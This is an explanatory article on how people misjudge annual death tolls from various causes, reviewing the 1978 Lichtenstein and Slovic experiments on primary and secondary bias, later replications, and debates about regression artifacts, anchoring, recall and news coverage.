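# Primary and secondary bias in judging how often lethal risks kill

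## How the 1978 study measured judgments of deadly risks

Primary bias and secondary bias are two patterns of error in people's estimates of how many deaths a cause produces in a year. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) ran five experiments with students and local citizens in Eugene, Oregon, and named the two patterns in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*. In one comparison, only 20% of students picked stroke over all accidents combined as the more likely cause of death, and on average the group judged accidents to be 25 times as likely. Stroke actually killed 85% more Americans than accidents did around 1970.

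Earlier psychology research gave reasons to expect both good and bad judgments. In laboratory tasks, people who watched sequences of lights or letters could usually report fairly accurately how often each had appeared. But Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, had argued that people often judge how frequent something is by how easily instances come to mind, or by how many do, which they called the availability heuristic. Someone might judge a town's divorce rate, for example, by thinking of divorces among acquaintances. The shortcut usually works because common events are easier to recall than rare ones, but it misleads when something other than frequency makes recall easy. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, but 105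 people chose the first position for most of the letters, because words that begin with K, for example, are easier to think of than words with K in third place.

People seemed likely to make the same mistake when judging how often different causes kill. Most people have seen few deaths first-hand and learn about others largely from newspapers and television. Lichtenstein and colleagues therefore expected people to overestimate deaths from dramatic causes such as homicide and underestimate deaths from "quiet killers".

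### Choosing between two causes

For the first experiment the researchers took 41 causes of death from official US statistics for 1968 to 1973. They left out obscure causes and ones whose toll swings widely from year to year. The list ran from smallpox, which had killed nobody in the country since 1949, to all diseases together. They called the official figures "true frequencies" for convenience, while acknowledging that these are statistical estimates too. (They suspected, for instance, that the records undercount suicide.)

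The researchers made 106 pairs from the 41 causes. In some pairs, one cause killed only slightly more people than the other. Fireworks, for example, killed 1.25 times as many people as measles. At the other extreme, stroke killed about 100,000 times as many as botulism, a rare food poisoning. The participants were 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organization whose members the researchers regarded as among the best-informed people in town. For each pair, participants imagined one person picked at random from the US population, marked the cause they judged more likely to kill that person in the next year, and wrote down how many times more likely they thought it was.

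Answers to the last question can be 1.2 or 500,000, which makes ordinary averages close to useless. The researchers therefore worked on a logarithmic scale, where the distance from 10 to 100 is the same as the distance from 10,000 to 100,000 because both are multiplications by ten. The average taken on that scale is the geometric mean. If three people answer 10, 100 and 100,000, the ordinary mean is 33,370, which depends almost entirely on the third answer, while the geometric mean is about 464. *Dead Reckoning* (Hakes and Viscusi, 2004) reports a later survey of 462 adults, whose ordinary mean estimate for botulism was 13,754, although it had killed only two people in the reference year. The geometric mean was 623, still far too high but much closer to what a typical respondent wrote.

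When someone chose the wrong cause, Lichtenstein and colleagues entered the inverse of that person's ratio. For example, they entered 0.2 for a person who thought measles was five times as deadly as fireworks.

The students chose correctly 71.3% of the time and the League members 76.8%, where guessing would give 50%. Both groups could generally tell which cause of death was more common when the true ratio was at least 2 to 1, but they were often wrong below that. The 2-to-1 mark is only a rough guide, though. Asthma killed 20 times as many people as tornadoes, but only 42% of the students chose it. Lightning killed 52 times as many as botulism, but most people in both groups chose botulism.

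People were much worse at estimating the ratios than at choosing the right cause. The median student was off by an average factor of 22.5, and the median League member by 17.6. Being well informed evidently helped people choose the right cause but did little to improve their ratio estimates. The League's average ratio was closer to the truth than the students' on only 62 of the 106 pairs, a margin that could be due to chance.

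Pairs with nearly the same true ratio could produce very different errors. Suicide killed 1.41 times as many people as accidental falls, and the students' average answer was 1.58. Their average answer was 356 for motor vehicle accidents compared with diabetes, where the true ratio was 1.42. *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser, 2005) uses the second pair to illustrate secondary bias.

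Even so, the students' answers were consistent with one another. They judged accidents 26.3 times as frequent as stroke, and stroke 10.5 times as frequent as emphysema, which implies that accidents are 276 times as frequent as emphysema. When they compared accidents with emphysema directly, their average was 269. The researchers checked 18 such sets of three causes in each group, and in every set the majority choices formed a consistent order. Random guessing could not produce this. People seemed to have a fairly stable sense of how common each cause is, though it was wrong in places.

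The second experiment tested whether these results were specific to causes of death. One new group of 111 students compared how often pairs of words occur in English text, and another group of 118 compared how many Americans work in various occupations. Both groups were more accurate than the students who had judged deaths. The correlation between judged and true ratios, on log scales, was .90 for words and .81 for occupations, against .69 for deaths. Students understated the ratio between causes of death once it passed about 50 to 1. They understated ratios between occupations only around 1,000 to 1, and did not understate large ratios between words. So the participants had no general trouble writing down big numbers.

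### Estimating the number of deaths

If people judge motor vehicle accidents to be 356 times as deadly as diabetes, the ratio alone doesn't show whether they are overestimating deaths from accidents, underestimating deaths from diabetes, or both. In the third experiment, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked directly for the yearly number of deaths.

The researchers gave 74 students an alphabetical list of causes of death and one annual death toll to start from. Forty students learned that motor vehicle accidents kill 50,000 Americans a year, and the other 34 learned that electrocution kills 1,000. Both numbers were close to the official ones. The students then estimated the tolls for the remaining 40 causes, and the researchers encouraged them to go back and change answers until the whole list looked right. The researchers dropped three people whose estimates added up to more than 50 million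 deaths and one whose answers were all below 1,000, which left 39 students in the motor vehicle group and 31 in the electrocution group.

The group with the larger starting figure gave higher average estimates for 34 of the 41 causes, probably because of anchoring, people's tendency to estimate closer to a number they have just seen. Otherwise the two groups agreed closely, with a correlation of .98 between their average estimates.

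### A curve and the distances from it

Each cause now had a true frequency and an average estimate, and the researchers plotted one against the other on log scales. If people had been right about everything, the points would have fallen on a straight diagonal. The researchers instead fitted the curve that best described the points. For the group with the 50,000 figure it was

log(estimate) = 0.07 × (log true frequency)² + 0.03 × log true frequency + 2.27

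with logarithms to base 10. At a true frequency of one death a year the first two terms vanish, and the curve gives 10 to the power 2.27, or about 186 deaths. At the 738,000 deaths a year from heart disease it gives roughly 72,000. The truth rises by a factor of 738,000 between those points and the curve by a factor of less than 400. It is flattest among the rare causes. Going from 10 true deaths to 100 raises the fitted estimate by less than double, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 raises it more than fourfold.

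The primary bias is the tendency to overestimate low frequencies and underestimate high ones, which flattens the curve. The curve crossed the diagonal at about 800 deaths a year in the 50,000 group and, less clearly, somewhere around 250 in the electrocution group.

The secondary bias is the part of people's error that the curve does not explain. It is measured by the residual, which is the difference, on the log scale, between the average estimate for a cause and the value the curve gives for that cause's true frequency. A positive residual means that people judged the cause to be more frequent than they typically judged causes that kill about as many, and a negative one means the reverse. Converted back from logarithms, the residual is the ratio of the estimate to the curve's value. Three causes from the 50,000 group illustrate this. The curve values here are the estimates divided by the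 ratios that the researchers reported; the formula above, with its rounded coefficients, gives somewhat higher ones.

| Cause | True deaths per year | Average estimate | Value on the curve (approx.) | Estimate divided by curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 380 | 1.82 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 4,000 | 2.10 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 6,300 | 0.34 |

The total error is the product of the two biases. For tornadoes, both biases raise the estimate. The curve overestimates deaths from a cause that kills that many people by a factor of about 4.2, and the residual multiplies this by 1.82, so the estimate is 7.6 times the true number. For diabetes, both biases lower the estimate, to about a twentieth of the true number.

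The two biases push estimates of homicide in opposite directions. For a cause that kills 18,860 people, as homicide does, the curve gives an estimate of only about a fifth of that number. The students' estimate was 2.10 times the curve's value, but still only 45% of the true number. Homicide therefore has one of the larger positive residuals on the list, even though the students underestimated it.

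Many retellings keep only the second statement and word it as if it were about the actual number of deaths. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) quotes a 2004 book by Rosen that says people overestimate deaths from "tornados, floods, fire, and homicide". The students did overestimate deaths from tornadoes and floods, but they estimated 3,814 deaths from fire when the true number was 7,380, and less than half the true number from homicide. Lichtenstein and colleagues had written that such causes were overestimated "relative to the regression line". Without that qualification, the claim is false for most of the common causes it names. The 50,000 group overestimated no cause whose true toll was above about 900. Their estimate for cancer was 1.70 times the value on the curve, but it was only 47,523 deaths when the true number was 328,000.

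A residual near zero can be misleading in the same way, because it means only that people made the usual error for a cause of that size. Lung cancer fell exactly on the curve, with a ratio of 1.00, even though the average estimate was 9,723 deaths and the true number was 75,850.

The secondary bias was similar in both groups. Their residuals correlated at .91, although each group had its own starting figure and its own curve. The students who started from electrocution estimated tornado deaths at 2.86 times the value on their curve, homicide deaths at 1.30 times and diabetes deaths at 0.22 times. These deviations differ in size from the other group's, and homicide's is much smaller, but all three are in the same direction as in that group.

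### How accurate people were overall

On log scales, the average estimates correlated with the true frequencies at .89 in the 50,000 group and .91 in the electrocution group. A correlation of 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. People clearly knew a lot about which causes of death are common and which are rare. But Lichtenstein and colleagues called the high correlations "deceptive", and they were right for two reasons.

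A correlation measures how closely the points fit a straight line, whichever line that is. Dividing every estimate by ten would leave the correlation unchanged. A line that is much too flat doesn't lower it either, so the primary bias has almost no effect on the figure of .89.

The other reason is that the true frequencies range over nearly a million to one, or about six powers of ten. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten is off by only one of those six, which is small compared with the gap between botulism and heart disease. The researchers pointed out that someone who knew only that botulism and lightning kill fewer people than cancer or accidents would already show a high correlation. In the same data, the students judged cancer to be about twice as deadly as heart disease, when heart disease killed more than twice as many people. They judged accidents to be about as deadly as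 all diseases, which killed 15 times as many. Averaging across people also raises the correlation. The median correlation for individual students was .66 in the 50,000 group and .77 in the other, and the lowest was .28.

In a related experiment, Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983, *Judged Lethality*) asked people how lethal various conditions are, rather than how many people die of them, using four mathematically equivalent forms of the question. The order in which people ranked the conditions hardly depended on the form and was fairly close to the order in public health statistics, but their numerical estimates varied enormously. This fits the 1978 results well and suggests that the height of the curve, and the exact point where overestimation turns into underestimation, depend partly on how the researchers asked the question.

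The study's general finding, that people overestimate small risks and underestimate large ones, has held up better than its particular numbers. Morgan and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University repeated the study in 1983 in *On Judging the Frequency of Lethal Events: A Replication*. According to Pachur, 17 participants estimated yearly US deaths for the same 41 causes, and each also worked out an analytical estimate for a sample of four of them. Hakes and Viscusi cite the replication alongside the original as evidence for the general finding, but such a small sample is a weak basis for claims about any single cause.

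Hakes and Viscusi's own survey is a stronger check on the primary bias. In 1998 they recruited adults of varied ages and education in Phoenix, Arizona, told them that 47,000 Americans had died in car accidents in 1990, and asked them to estimate the deaths from 23 causes. The curve fitted to the estimates had the same flattened, upward-bending shape. On that curve, a cause that kills one person a year was estimated to kill about 305. Respondents tended to overestimate causes that kill fewer than about 1,500 people a year and underestimate those that kill more. This crossover point was nearly twice as high as in the 1978 group that had been given a similar starting figure. It was higher among college graduates than among everyone else, and the graduates' estimates for the biggest killers were more accurate. They put heart disease, which killed 720,000 people, at 82,571 deaths, while respondents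 without a degree put it at 27,768.

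## Why estimates are too high for rare causes and too low for common ones

Whether people overestimate a fairly rare cause depends partly on the questionnaire. Estimates changed from too high to too low at about 800 deaths a year in the group given the 50,000 figure, but at only about 250 in the group given the electrocution figure. The first group therefore overestimated five causes that the second underestimated: lightning, nonvenomous animals, excess cold, syphilis and infectious hepatitis. Lightning, for example, killed 107 people a year, and the groups' average estimates were 128 and 64. In Germany, Hertwig and colleagues told 45 people only that about 850,000 Germans die each year from all causes. The curve they fitted to the median estimates changes from overestimation to underestimation at about 70 deaths.

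Every group's judgments rose too little as the true frequencies rose, though. In the paired comparisons, a slope of 1 would mean that the judged ratio between two causes grows tenfold when the true ratio does. The League members' slope was .70, so their judged ratios grew only fivefold. The students' slope was about .57, inferred from the paper's predicted ratio of 1,002 for stroke against botulism, so their judged ratios grew less than fourfold.

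### The explanations from 1978

People's reluctance to give very large or very small numbers may play some part at the extremes, but it can hardly explain a flattening that began at ratios of only about 50 to 1. Lichtenstein and colleagues rejected this explanation because the slope for word comparisons was 1.03. Their argument is weakened by the narrower range of the word pairs, whose largest true ratio was about 6,000 to 1, against more than 100,000 to 1 among the causes of death. A footnote in their paper also reports that the slope was only .58 when Carroll asked people in 1971 to estimate word frequencies directly.

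The researchers also ruled out averaging as the explanation. Wrong choices enter the average as fractions, so a minority who picked the wrong cause could greatly lower it. But 96% of the students correctly picked stroke over botulism, and their average ratio was still 106, when the true ratio was 102,000. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the reason either. Hertwig and colleagues paid half of their participants for accuracy, and the median correlation between a person's ranking of the causes and the true ranking was .51 for those who were paid for accuracy and .49 for those who weren't.

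Anchoring is a more plausible explanation. People may start from one value and adjust it too little for each cause, which would pull all their estimates toward that value. The starting figures clearly affected estimates in the 1978 study, but unevenly. The average estimate from the group given the 50,000 figure was more than four times the other group's for botulism, only 9% higher for cancer, and lower for all diseases together.

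The estimates also can't have been pulled toward the supplied number, 50,000. Someone who starts there and adjusts too little should overestimate every cause that kills fewer than 50,000 people, yet these students greatly underestimated diabetes, which killed fewer than that. Perhaps they anchored on a typical value for the list instead, as people seem to do in laboratory studies of frequency judgment. But that hypothesis is hard to distinguish from any other in which estimates are pulled toward the middle.

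Lichtenstein and colleagues found some indirect support for anchoring in the first pair each group saw. The first pair of causes of death received a low average ratio, 4.3 from the students, while the first pairs of words and occupations received 116 and 265. Judgments of deaths were also the flattest. But with only three kinds of material, the topic could explain this just as well, and judgments of occupations were flatter than those of words despite the higher first ratio.

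The remaining explanation relies on the availability heuristic. In a 1966 memory experiment, Cohen found that people who recalled any words from a category recalled about the same number whether the category was large or small. If people likewise remember about as many deaths from measles as from diabetes, and base their estimates on these memories, their estimates for the two will be too similar.

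Hertwig and colleagues tested the premise that recall depends on frequency, and their results support it. They asked 40 people how many deaths from each of the 41 causes they could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances, and asked two other groups of 60 the same about cases of various cancers and infectious diseases. The number of recalled cases correlated with true frequency at .77 for the causes of death, .61 for the cancers and .43 for the infections.

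A milder version of the explanation is still plausible, however. These are rank correlations, which compare only the order of the causes. If people recalled one, two and three cases of causes that kill ten, a thousand and a hundred thousand, the rank correlation would be perfect, even though the numbers recalled would be far too close together. Most people also know no one who has died of measles or lightning, so they can't use memories of acquaintances to tell a cause that kills 5 people a year from one that kills 100. The curve is indeed flattest among the rare causes. And someone who remembers two deaths from stroke must still guess how to scale that up to a whole country.

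### Regression toward the mean

Hertwig and colleagues explored whether the flat curve comes from random error instead. Two measures that correlate imperfectly always show regression toward the mean. In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, Gigerenzer (2018) illustrates this with Francis Galton's observation from the 1880s that the sons of tall fathers were on average shorter than their fathers. The fathers of tall sons were also on average shorter than their sons, so heights were not converging.

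The appendix to Hertwig and colleagues' paper applies this to risks. Let X be the true toll of a cause and Y someone's estimate of it, both on log scales and both measured from their own averages. Suppose that X and Y have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread (standard deviation) and a correlation of ρ. The line that best predicts one measure from the other has a slope equal to the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads. Here that ratio is 1, so

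E(Y | X = x) = ρx

E(X | Y = y) = ρy

where E(Y | X = x) means the average estimate for causes whose true toll is x. With a correlation of .7, causes that lie two units above the average draw estimates that lie only 1.4 units above it, which looks like underestimation. But estimates that lie two units above the average belong to causes that lie 1.4 units above it, which looks like overestimation.

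The German data show this reversal. Hertwig and colleagues fitted one curve that predicts individual estimates from true tolls and another that predicts true tolls from estimates:

log(estimate) = 1.5 + 0.057 × log(true toll) + 0.099 × (log true toll)²

log(true toll) = 1.27 + 0.47 × log(estimate) + 0.045 × (log estimate)²

| | 10 deaths | 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted estimate for a cause with this true toll | 45 | 18,200 |
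| Predicted true toll behind an estimate of this size | 61 | 55,600 |

The first curve shows people overestimating rare causes and underestimating common ones. The second shows the opposite, since an estimate of 10 goes with about 61 actual deaths and an estimate of 100,000 with about 55,600. Gigerenzer concludes that neither bias exists and that the pattern found in 1978 is "a statistical artifact". Hertwig and colleagues were more careful, pointing out that the two curves would be mirror images if regression explained everything, and they are not. At 100,000 deaths, for instance, the first curve is too low by a factor of 5.5 and the second by a factor of 1.8. They suggested that people may avoid very high numbers or deliberately pull uncertain estimates toward the average.

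### Whether random error can flatten the curve

Random error in people's estimates does not by itself produce the primary bias. Suppose a cause kills 1,000 people a year and guesses scatter evenly around this number on a log scale, with as many people writing 100 as 10,000. The geometric mean of the guesses is then 1,000. If the same holds for every cause, the geometric means all equal the true death tolls, however widely the individual guesses vary.

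The formula for the slope gives the same answer. If the true tolls have a spread of 1.6 log units and the random error has a spread of 1.2, the estimates have a spread of 2.0, because the squares of independent spreads add. The correlation falls to .8, so the slope is .8 × 2.0 / 1.6, or exactly 1. The error weakens the correlation but widens the estimates by just enough to compensate. Only the line that predicts true tolls from estimates becomes flatter, with a slope of .8 × 1.6 / 2.0, or .64.

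The appendix gets a different result because it assumes that estimates and true tolls have equal spreads. If estimates contain random error and still vary no more than the true tolls, the part of them that follows the true tolls must already rise too slowly, which is what needs explaining. Errors in the official statistics would flatten the curve by widening the spread of the recorded tolls, but they would have to be enormous to matter on a list that runs from one death to more than a million.

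Group averages provide a further test, since averaging 39 people's answers cancels most of the random error. None of these papers reports whether the reversal appears in the 1978 averages, but this can be checked from the published table. The following figures are a new calculation from that table. They exclude smallpox because it caused no deaths, and zero has no logarithm.

The true tolls have a spread of 1.61 log units, while the average estimates have a spread of .79 in the 50,000 group and .94 in the electrocution group, so the assumption of equal spreads is badly wrong. Straight lines that predict the estimates from the true tolls have slopes of .43 and .53. Lines that predict the true tolls from the estimates have slopes of about 1.8 and 1.6, but a reversal would require slopes below 1.

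The same result appears without any line. In the 50,000 group, nine causes had average estimates under 400, and all nine killed fewer people than the students thought. Leaving aside motor vehicle accidents, whose toll the students knew, seven causes had average estimates above 8,000, and all seven killed more people than the students thought. The primary bias therefore still appears when the causes are sorted by estimate instead of by true toll.

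The remaining scatter in these averages isn't random either. The two groups had very similar residuals, which unsystematic error could not produce in separate groups of people. Gigerenzer's conclusion therefore goes too far. The reversal among individual answers is real, and it is useful because it means that a very low guess is, on average, too low, but it doesn't make the flatness of the averages an artifact.

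### Why it can be rational to shrink an estimate

This objection doesn't apply to a psychological version of the regression account, which Hertwig and colleagues call the regressed-frequency mechanism. On this hypothesis, people keep track of how often each risk occurs through obituaries, news reports and their own experience, and they know the frequencies roughly correctly. But their estimates end up closer to the average because they process this information unreliably. The hypothesis includes this shift toward the average, so it doesn't rely on random error alone to produce it.

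To get predictions, Hertwig and colleagues moved each true toll 10% of the way toward the average toll on the list. They took the 10% from students' estimates in an earlier study of diseases. This rule was among the better predictors of which of two risks people would choose, but it fails to predict the size of their estimates. The average toll on the German list was about 40,000, so the rule predicts an estimate of about 4,000 for lightning, which killed 7 people. The median estimate was 10. For heart disease, the rule predicts roughly 374,000, and the median estimate was 50,000. The paper's test of the estimates did not detect these errors because it measured only how well the estimates rose and fell with the predictions. Moving the logarithm of each toll toward the average logarithm would give predictions much closer to what people wrote.

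Such a pull can be a sensible response to a poor memory. Suppose that the tolls on a list center on 1,000 deaths, with a spread of 1.6 log units, and that someone's memory of each toll is right on average but has a random error of 1.2. If memory suggests 10 deaths for some cause, the true number is probably higher, because far more causes on the list kill 100 people a year than kill one. To make the average squared error as small as possible, the person should keep only a fraction of the distance between the remembered value and the center:

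1.6² / (1.6² + 1.2²) = .64

The best answer is then about 50 when the remembered figure is 10, and about 19,000 when it is 100,000. Adjusting the estimates this way reduces the typical error from a factor of 16 to a factor of 9. Hertwig and colleagues cite a similar model by Huttenlocher, Hedges and Vevea (2000), in which people combine what they remember about an item with what is typical of its category, and rely more on the category when they are less sure of the item.

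Averaging many such estimates cancels people's independent errors but doesn't remove the bias, because everyone's estimates shrink toward the same center. The slope of the averages stays at .64 even if each person has made the best possible use of what they remember. The flat curve of 1978 therefore doesn't show whether the students reasoned well or badly. Anchoring on the middle of the list, or having too few memories to tell rare causes apart, would produce a similar curve, and none of these experiments distinguishes among the three explanations.

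### Whether people know the risks of their own age group

All these explanations assume that people have some reason to know national death tolls. Benjamin and Dougan questioned this in 1997, arguing that a 20-year-old has little use for the number of Americans who die of strokes and may know much more about what kills 20-year-olds. In *Individuals' Estimates of the Risks of Death*, Benjamin, Dougan and Buschena (2001) found no evidence in new survey data that people underestimate common risks.

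Benjamin and colleagues found that people slightly overestimated extremely rare risks, which they attributed to truncation. If a cause kills one person a year, a guess can be far too high but hardly too low. Truncation may well matter for causes like botulism. But tornadoes killed 90 people a year, which left plenty of room for low guesses, and the students in 1978 still overestimated them.

*Estimates of Own Lethal Risks and Anchoring Effects* (Armantier, 2006) offers another explanation for the accurate answers. Participants in the 2001 study estimated national tolls before those for their own age group, so their national figures could have served as anchors. Armantier ran six groups of 35 students, some of whom filled in one survey and others two. The table gives the slopes of the lines that predict estimates from true tolls. These slopes are based on raw numbers, so they aren't comparable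 with the log-scale slopes above, but the correct value is still 1.

| Deaths to estimate | Only this survey | After the national survey |
|---|---|---|
| Own age group | .20 | .85 |
| People aged 40 to 44 | .17 | .82 |

Students seemed to know their own age group's risks well only if they had first estimated the national death tolls. Their estimates for people in their early forties improved just as much, although they had no special knowledge of that group.

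Anchoring explains both results. National tolls are much larger than those for a single age group, so people who start from them and adjust too little give higher estimates for every cause. Homicide killed 3,109 people aged 20 to 24. Students of that age estimated 643 when they completed only the survey about their age group and 2,200 when they completed the national survey first, which was much closer. Stroke killed 35 people of that age, and the students' estimate rose from 106 to 843, further from the actual toll.

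Armantier did find that people ranked the causes somewhat more accurately for their own age group. Students who filled in a single survey misplaced a cause by an average of 6.5 ranks for their own age group, 7.9 for people aged 40 to 44 and 9.3 for the whole population. Their answers about their own age group also varied less from person to person. They may therefore know better which causes are more common at their age, even though their numbers are just as biased. People also seem to misjudge their overall risk of dying. In *YOLO*, Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle found that younger people overestimate their risk of dying in the near future, while older people overestimate their long-run chances of survival.

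## Why some causes are misjudged more than others equally common

The explanations for the flat curve apply equally to all causes that kill the same number of people, so they can't explain why the students in the 50,000 group estimated four times as many deaths from homicide as from diabetes, even though diabetes killed twice as many people.

These errors are highly consistent across groups. In the paired comparisons, Lichtenstein and colleagues measured the secondary bias by how far each pair's average judged ratio lay from the fitted line. Across 101 pairs, the students' residuals correlated at .90 with those of the League members, close to the .91 between the two groups that estimated death tolls. The groups must have shared some source of error, but they all lived in the same town and judged the same list of causes, so the correlations don't show what it was.

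### What might distort people's sense of a cause

Lichtenstein and colleagues thought the press was partly responsible. If newspapers report most murders and hardly any deaths from diabetes, even a reader who remembers the news perfectly will overestimate how common murder is relative to death from diabetes.

People's own lives could mislead them in a similar way. Students mostly know other young people, who seldom die of stroke, stomach cancer or diabetes but do die in car accidents. As this would predict, the students underestimated all three diseases relative to the curve and overestimated vehicle accidents. But the League members, who were probably older on average, made almost the same errors. Only 23% of them picked stroke over accidents as the more common cause of death, hardly more than among the students.

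People might also remember vivid deaths better than ordinary ones, even when they have heard of just as many of each. Laboratory research gave some reason to doubt this, because people judge a word repeated in close succession to be less frequent than one whose repetitions are spread out. Disasters that kill many people at once might therefore be expected to seem rarer. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggested that disasters differ because they are emotionally charged, which may make people think about them more.

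Finally, people may confuse how many deaths a condition causes with how likely it is to kill someone who has it. Smallpox is far deadlier than smallpox vaccination, but nobody in the United States was catching smallpox, and the vaccine killed about eight people a year there. Only 26% of the students chose the vaccine as the more likely cause of death.

### Testing the explanations with eight measures

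In their fourth experiment, Lichtenstein and colleagues collected eight measures for each cause. A new group of 61 students rated how often they had heard of each cause in the media, both as a cause of death and as a cause of suffering. They also reported whether anyone they knew had died or suffered from it. The researchers counted the deaths that the local newspaper, the Eugene *Register-Guard*, reported in alternate months of 1975, and measured how much space the reports took up. Thirteen employees of a research institute estimated how many people die in a typical fatal episode, and 31 students rated how likely each condition is to kill someone who has it.

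The newspaper's coverage bore little relation to the death tolls. It reported 9.6 times as many deaths from homicide as from suicide (278 versus 29), although homicide killed 23% fewer people. Nineteen of the 41 causes, including diabetes and breast cancer, never appeared.

The table shows how well each measure correlated with the residuals of the direct estimates.

| Measure | 50,000 group | Electrocution group |
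|---|---|---|
| Deaths reported in the newspaper | .59 | .56 |
| Heard of in the media as a cause of suffering | .46 | .44 |
| Heard of in the media as a cause of death | .45 | .48 |
| Newspaper space | .45 | .36 |
| Deaths in a typical fatal episode | .29 | .40 |
| Suffering among people the rater knows | .22 | .16 |
| Deaths among people the rater knows | .19 | .19 |
| Likelihood that the condition kills | .04 | .08 |

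When the researchers combined the measures in regressions, only the number of reported deaths and the size of a typical episode helped predict the residuals in both groups. There was almost no evidence that people confuse a condition's deadliness with its death toll. Heart disease and emphysema, for instance, received above-average ratings for deadliness, but the students still underestimated their death tolls relative to the curve.

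The evidence for blaming the press is weaker than it looks, because the residuals from the paired comparisons had different predictors: how often people had heard a cause described as deadly, deaths among people they knew, and the condition's deadliness, which had a negative weight.

The correlation with newspaper reports also depends heavily on two entries, motor vehicle accidents and all accidents. A new calculation from the published tables reproduces the correlations of .59 and .56, but removing these two entries lowers them to .26 and .18. The 50,000 group had been told the toll from motor vehicle accidents, so its estimate for all accidents logically had to be at least as high. The next-largest residual in that group was for pregnancy, childbirth and abortion, which the students estimated at 2.98 times the curve's value, although the newspaper had reported no deaths from that cause.

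### Warning people about the bias

If publicity and vivid memories mislead people, knowing this might help them correct their judgments. In the fifth experiment, Lichtenstein and colleagues gave new students 31 pairs of causes, 21 of which the original students had badly misjudged. Thirty of them first read a warning that publicity, memorable cases and ease of imagining can distort judgments, and that they should try to avoid this. Another 22 read no warning. The warned students had the highest share of correct choices on 10 pairs, the unwarned students on 12 and the original students on 9.

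In a second attempt, 56 students saw the original average answer for each of 19 pairs, learned that all 19 were badly wrong, and tried to improve on them. Twenty-nine also read about the likely sources of error, with worked examples. On average, 53.8% of these 29 came closer to the truth than the original answer, compared with 52.4% of the others.

The experiment provides no evidence that publicity causes the errors, but its failure doesn't prove that explanation wrong. Someone who knows that newspapers exaggerate murder still doesn't know by how much, or how many people die of diabetes.

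### How the press covers causes of death

Later research leaves little doubt that coverage is skewed. Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic, two of the 1978 researchers, published *Newspaper Coverage of Causes of Death* in 1979. They found about three times as many articles about homicide as about all diseases combined, according to a passage quoted in the online analysis *Charting Death*. The passage also gives deaths from disease as almost 1,000 times deaths from homicide, but that figure is probably a mistake, because the ratio calculated from the tolls on the 1978 list is about 92.

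News coverage is still out of proportion to deaths. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares American deaths in 2023 with articles in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths from the 15 causes it examines but received only 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism received more than half, although terrorism killed 16 people that year. Coverage was very similar across the three outlets, despite their quite different politics.

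Calvin Isch, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, analyzed a longer record of 823,406 American news articles from 1999 to 2020. Gardiner and Allan report in *How News Coverage Distorts America’s Leading Causes of Death* that there was one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease and 36 articles for every death from terrorism.

These comparisons measure newspaper coverage, not what readers believe. Our World in Data also cites a survey in which 33% of Americans who often followed local crime news were extremely concerned about crime, compared with 10% of those who rarely did. But being concerned about crime is different from estimating how many people die, and people may read more crime news because they are already worried.

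### Four mechanisms compared

Hertwig and colleagues tested more directly whether people rely on the press. They compared two versions of the availability heuristic with two hypotheses that people know something about the frequencies themselves. Each of these four mechanisms assigns a number to every risk. The predicted share of people who choose risk A over risk B is A's number divided by the sum of the two. If A's number is 30 and B's is 10, 75% of people should choose A. To treat the mechanisms alike, they first moved all four sets of numbers slightly toward their averages.

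In the first study, 45 German students judged the 106 pairs from 1978, and 65 others judged pairs of cancers or of infectious diseases. In the second, 40 students judged all 276 pairs of 24 cancers, and another 40 did the same for 24 infections. For the cancers and infections, participants judged which had more new cases each year, not which killed more people. The errors below are typical (root mean square) gaps between the predicted and actual shares of people choosing a risk, averaged over the sets.

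| Mechanism | Number assigned to each risk | Error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Availability by recall | Cases people recalled among family, friends and acquaintances | 19.8 |
| Regressed frequency | True frequency, moved 10% toward the average | 20.5 |
| Fluency | Mentions in a German newspaper archive | 26.6 |
| Risk category | Average for the category, such as accidents or diseases | 29.2 |

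The fluency mechanism predicted choices no better overall when the researchers measured fluency by how quickly people recognized a disease's name. It predicted choices well for cancers, where newspaper mentions did at least as well as recalled cases, but badly for infections.

Recall and regressed frequency are almost tied in the table, but regressed frequency can't explain the secondary bias, because it gives the same estimate for any two causes with the same toll. It also always ranks the more common risk higher, so it can never predict that most people will choose the wrong one. Most people did choose wrongly in 199 of the 736 pairs analyzed. Recall of deaths among acquaintances predicted 162 of these wrong majorities, but it also predicted 74 that didn't occur. Most participants therefore chose wrongly in about 69% of the pairs where recall predicted they would.

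Recall can't be the whole explanation, because most people know nobody who has had most of these diseases. In the second study, students recalled more cases of one disease than the other in only 24% of pairs. In those pairs, recall predicted 78% of the choices between cancers but only 63% of the choices between infections. Hertwig and colleagues concluded that people switch between strategies, perhaps using a general sense of frequency when they recall no cases.

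### Personal experience and dread

People might also judge a risk by the emotion it arouses, such as dread, a shortcut called the affect heuristic. Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann, in *How Do People Judge Risks* (2012), compared this explanation with recall among students in Switzerland. Thirty-three students chose which of two cancers kills more people, and 45 others did the same for the 1978 causes. Among choices for which both recall and dread made a prediction, recall was correct for 74.0% of the cancer choices and dread for 54.4%, compared with 81.5% and 76.7% for the 1978 causes.

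Dread predicted people's answers about as well as recall did when the question was how much the government should spend to prevent one death from each cause, or which cause posed the higher risk of dying. People's feelings may therefore have more influence on which risks they want the government to reduce than on how many deaths they think each one causes.

Pachur and colleagues also asked how many cases people remembered from news, films and novels. Adding these to the cases from people's own lives made the predictions worse. Neither floods nor measles killed anyone in Switzerland in the years studied, and the median estimate for each was 15 deaths. Yet people recalled an average of 126 flood deaths from the media and none from measles.

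The paper suggests that media coverage may have inflated estimates of homicide, which it ranks as the 15th most common cause of death but 8th in people's estimates. The rank of 8th counts all causes with the same estimate as one. Counted separately, thirteen causes had higher median estimates than homicide, which tied for 14th with five others, so people ranked it almost exactly right.

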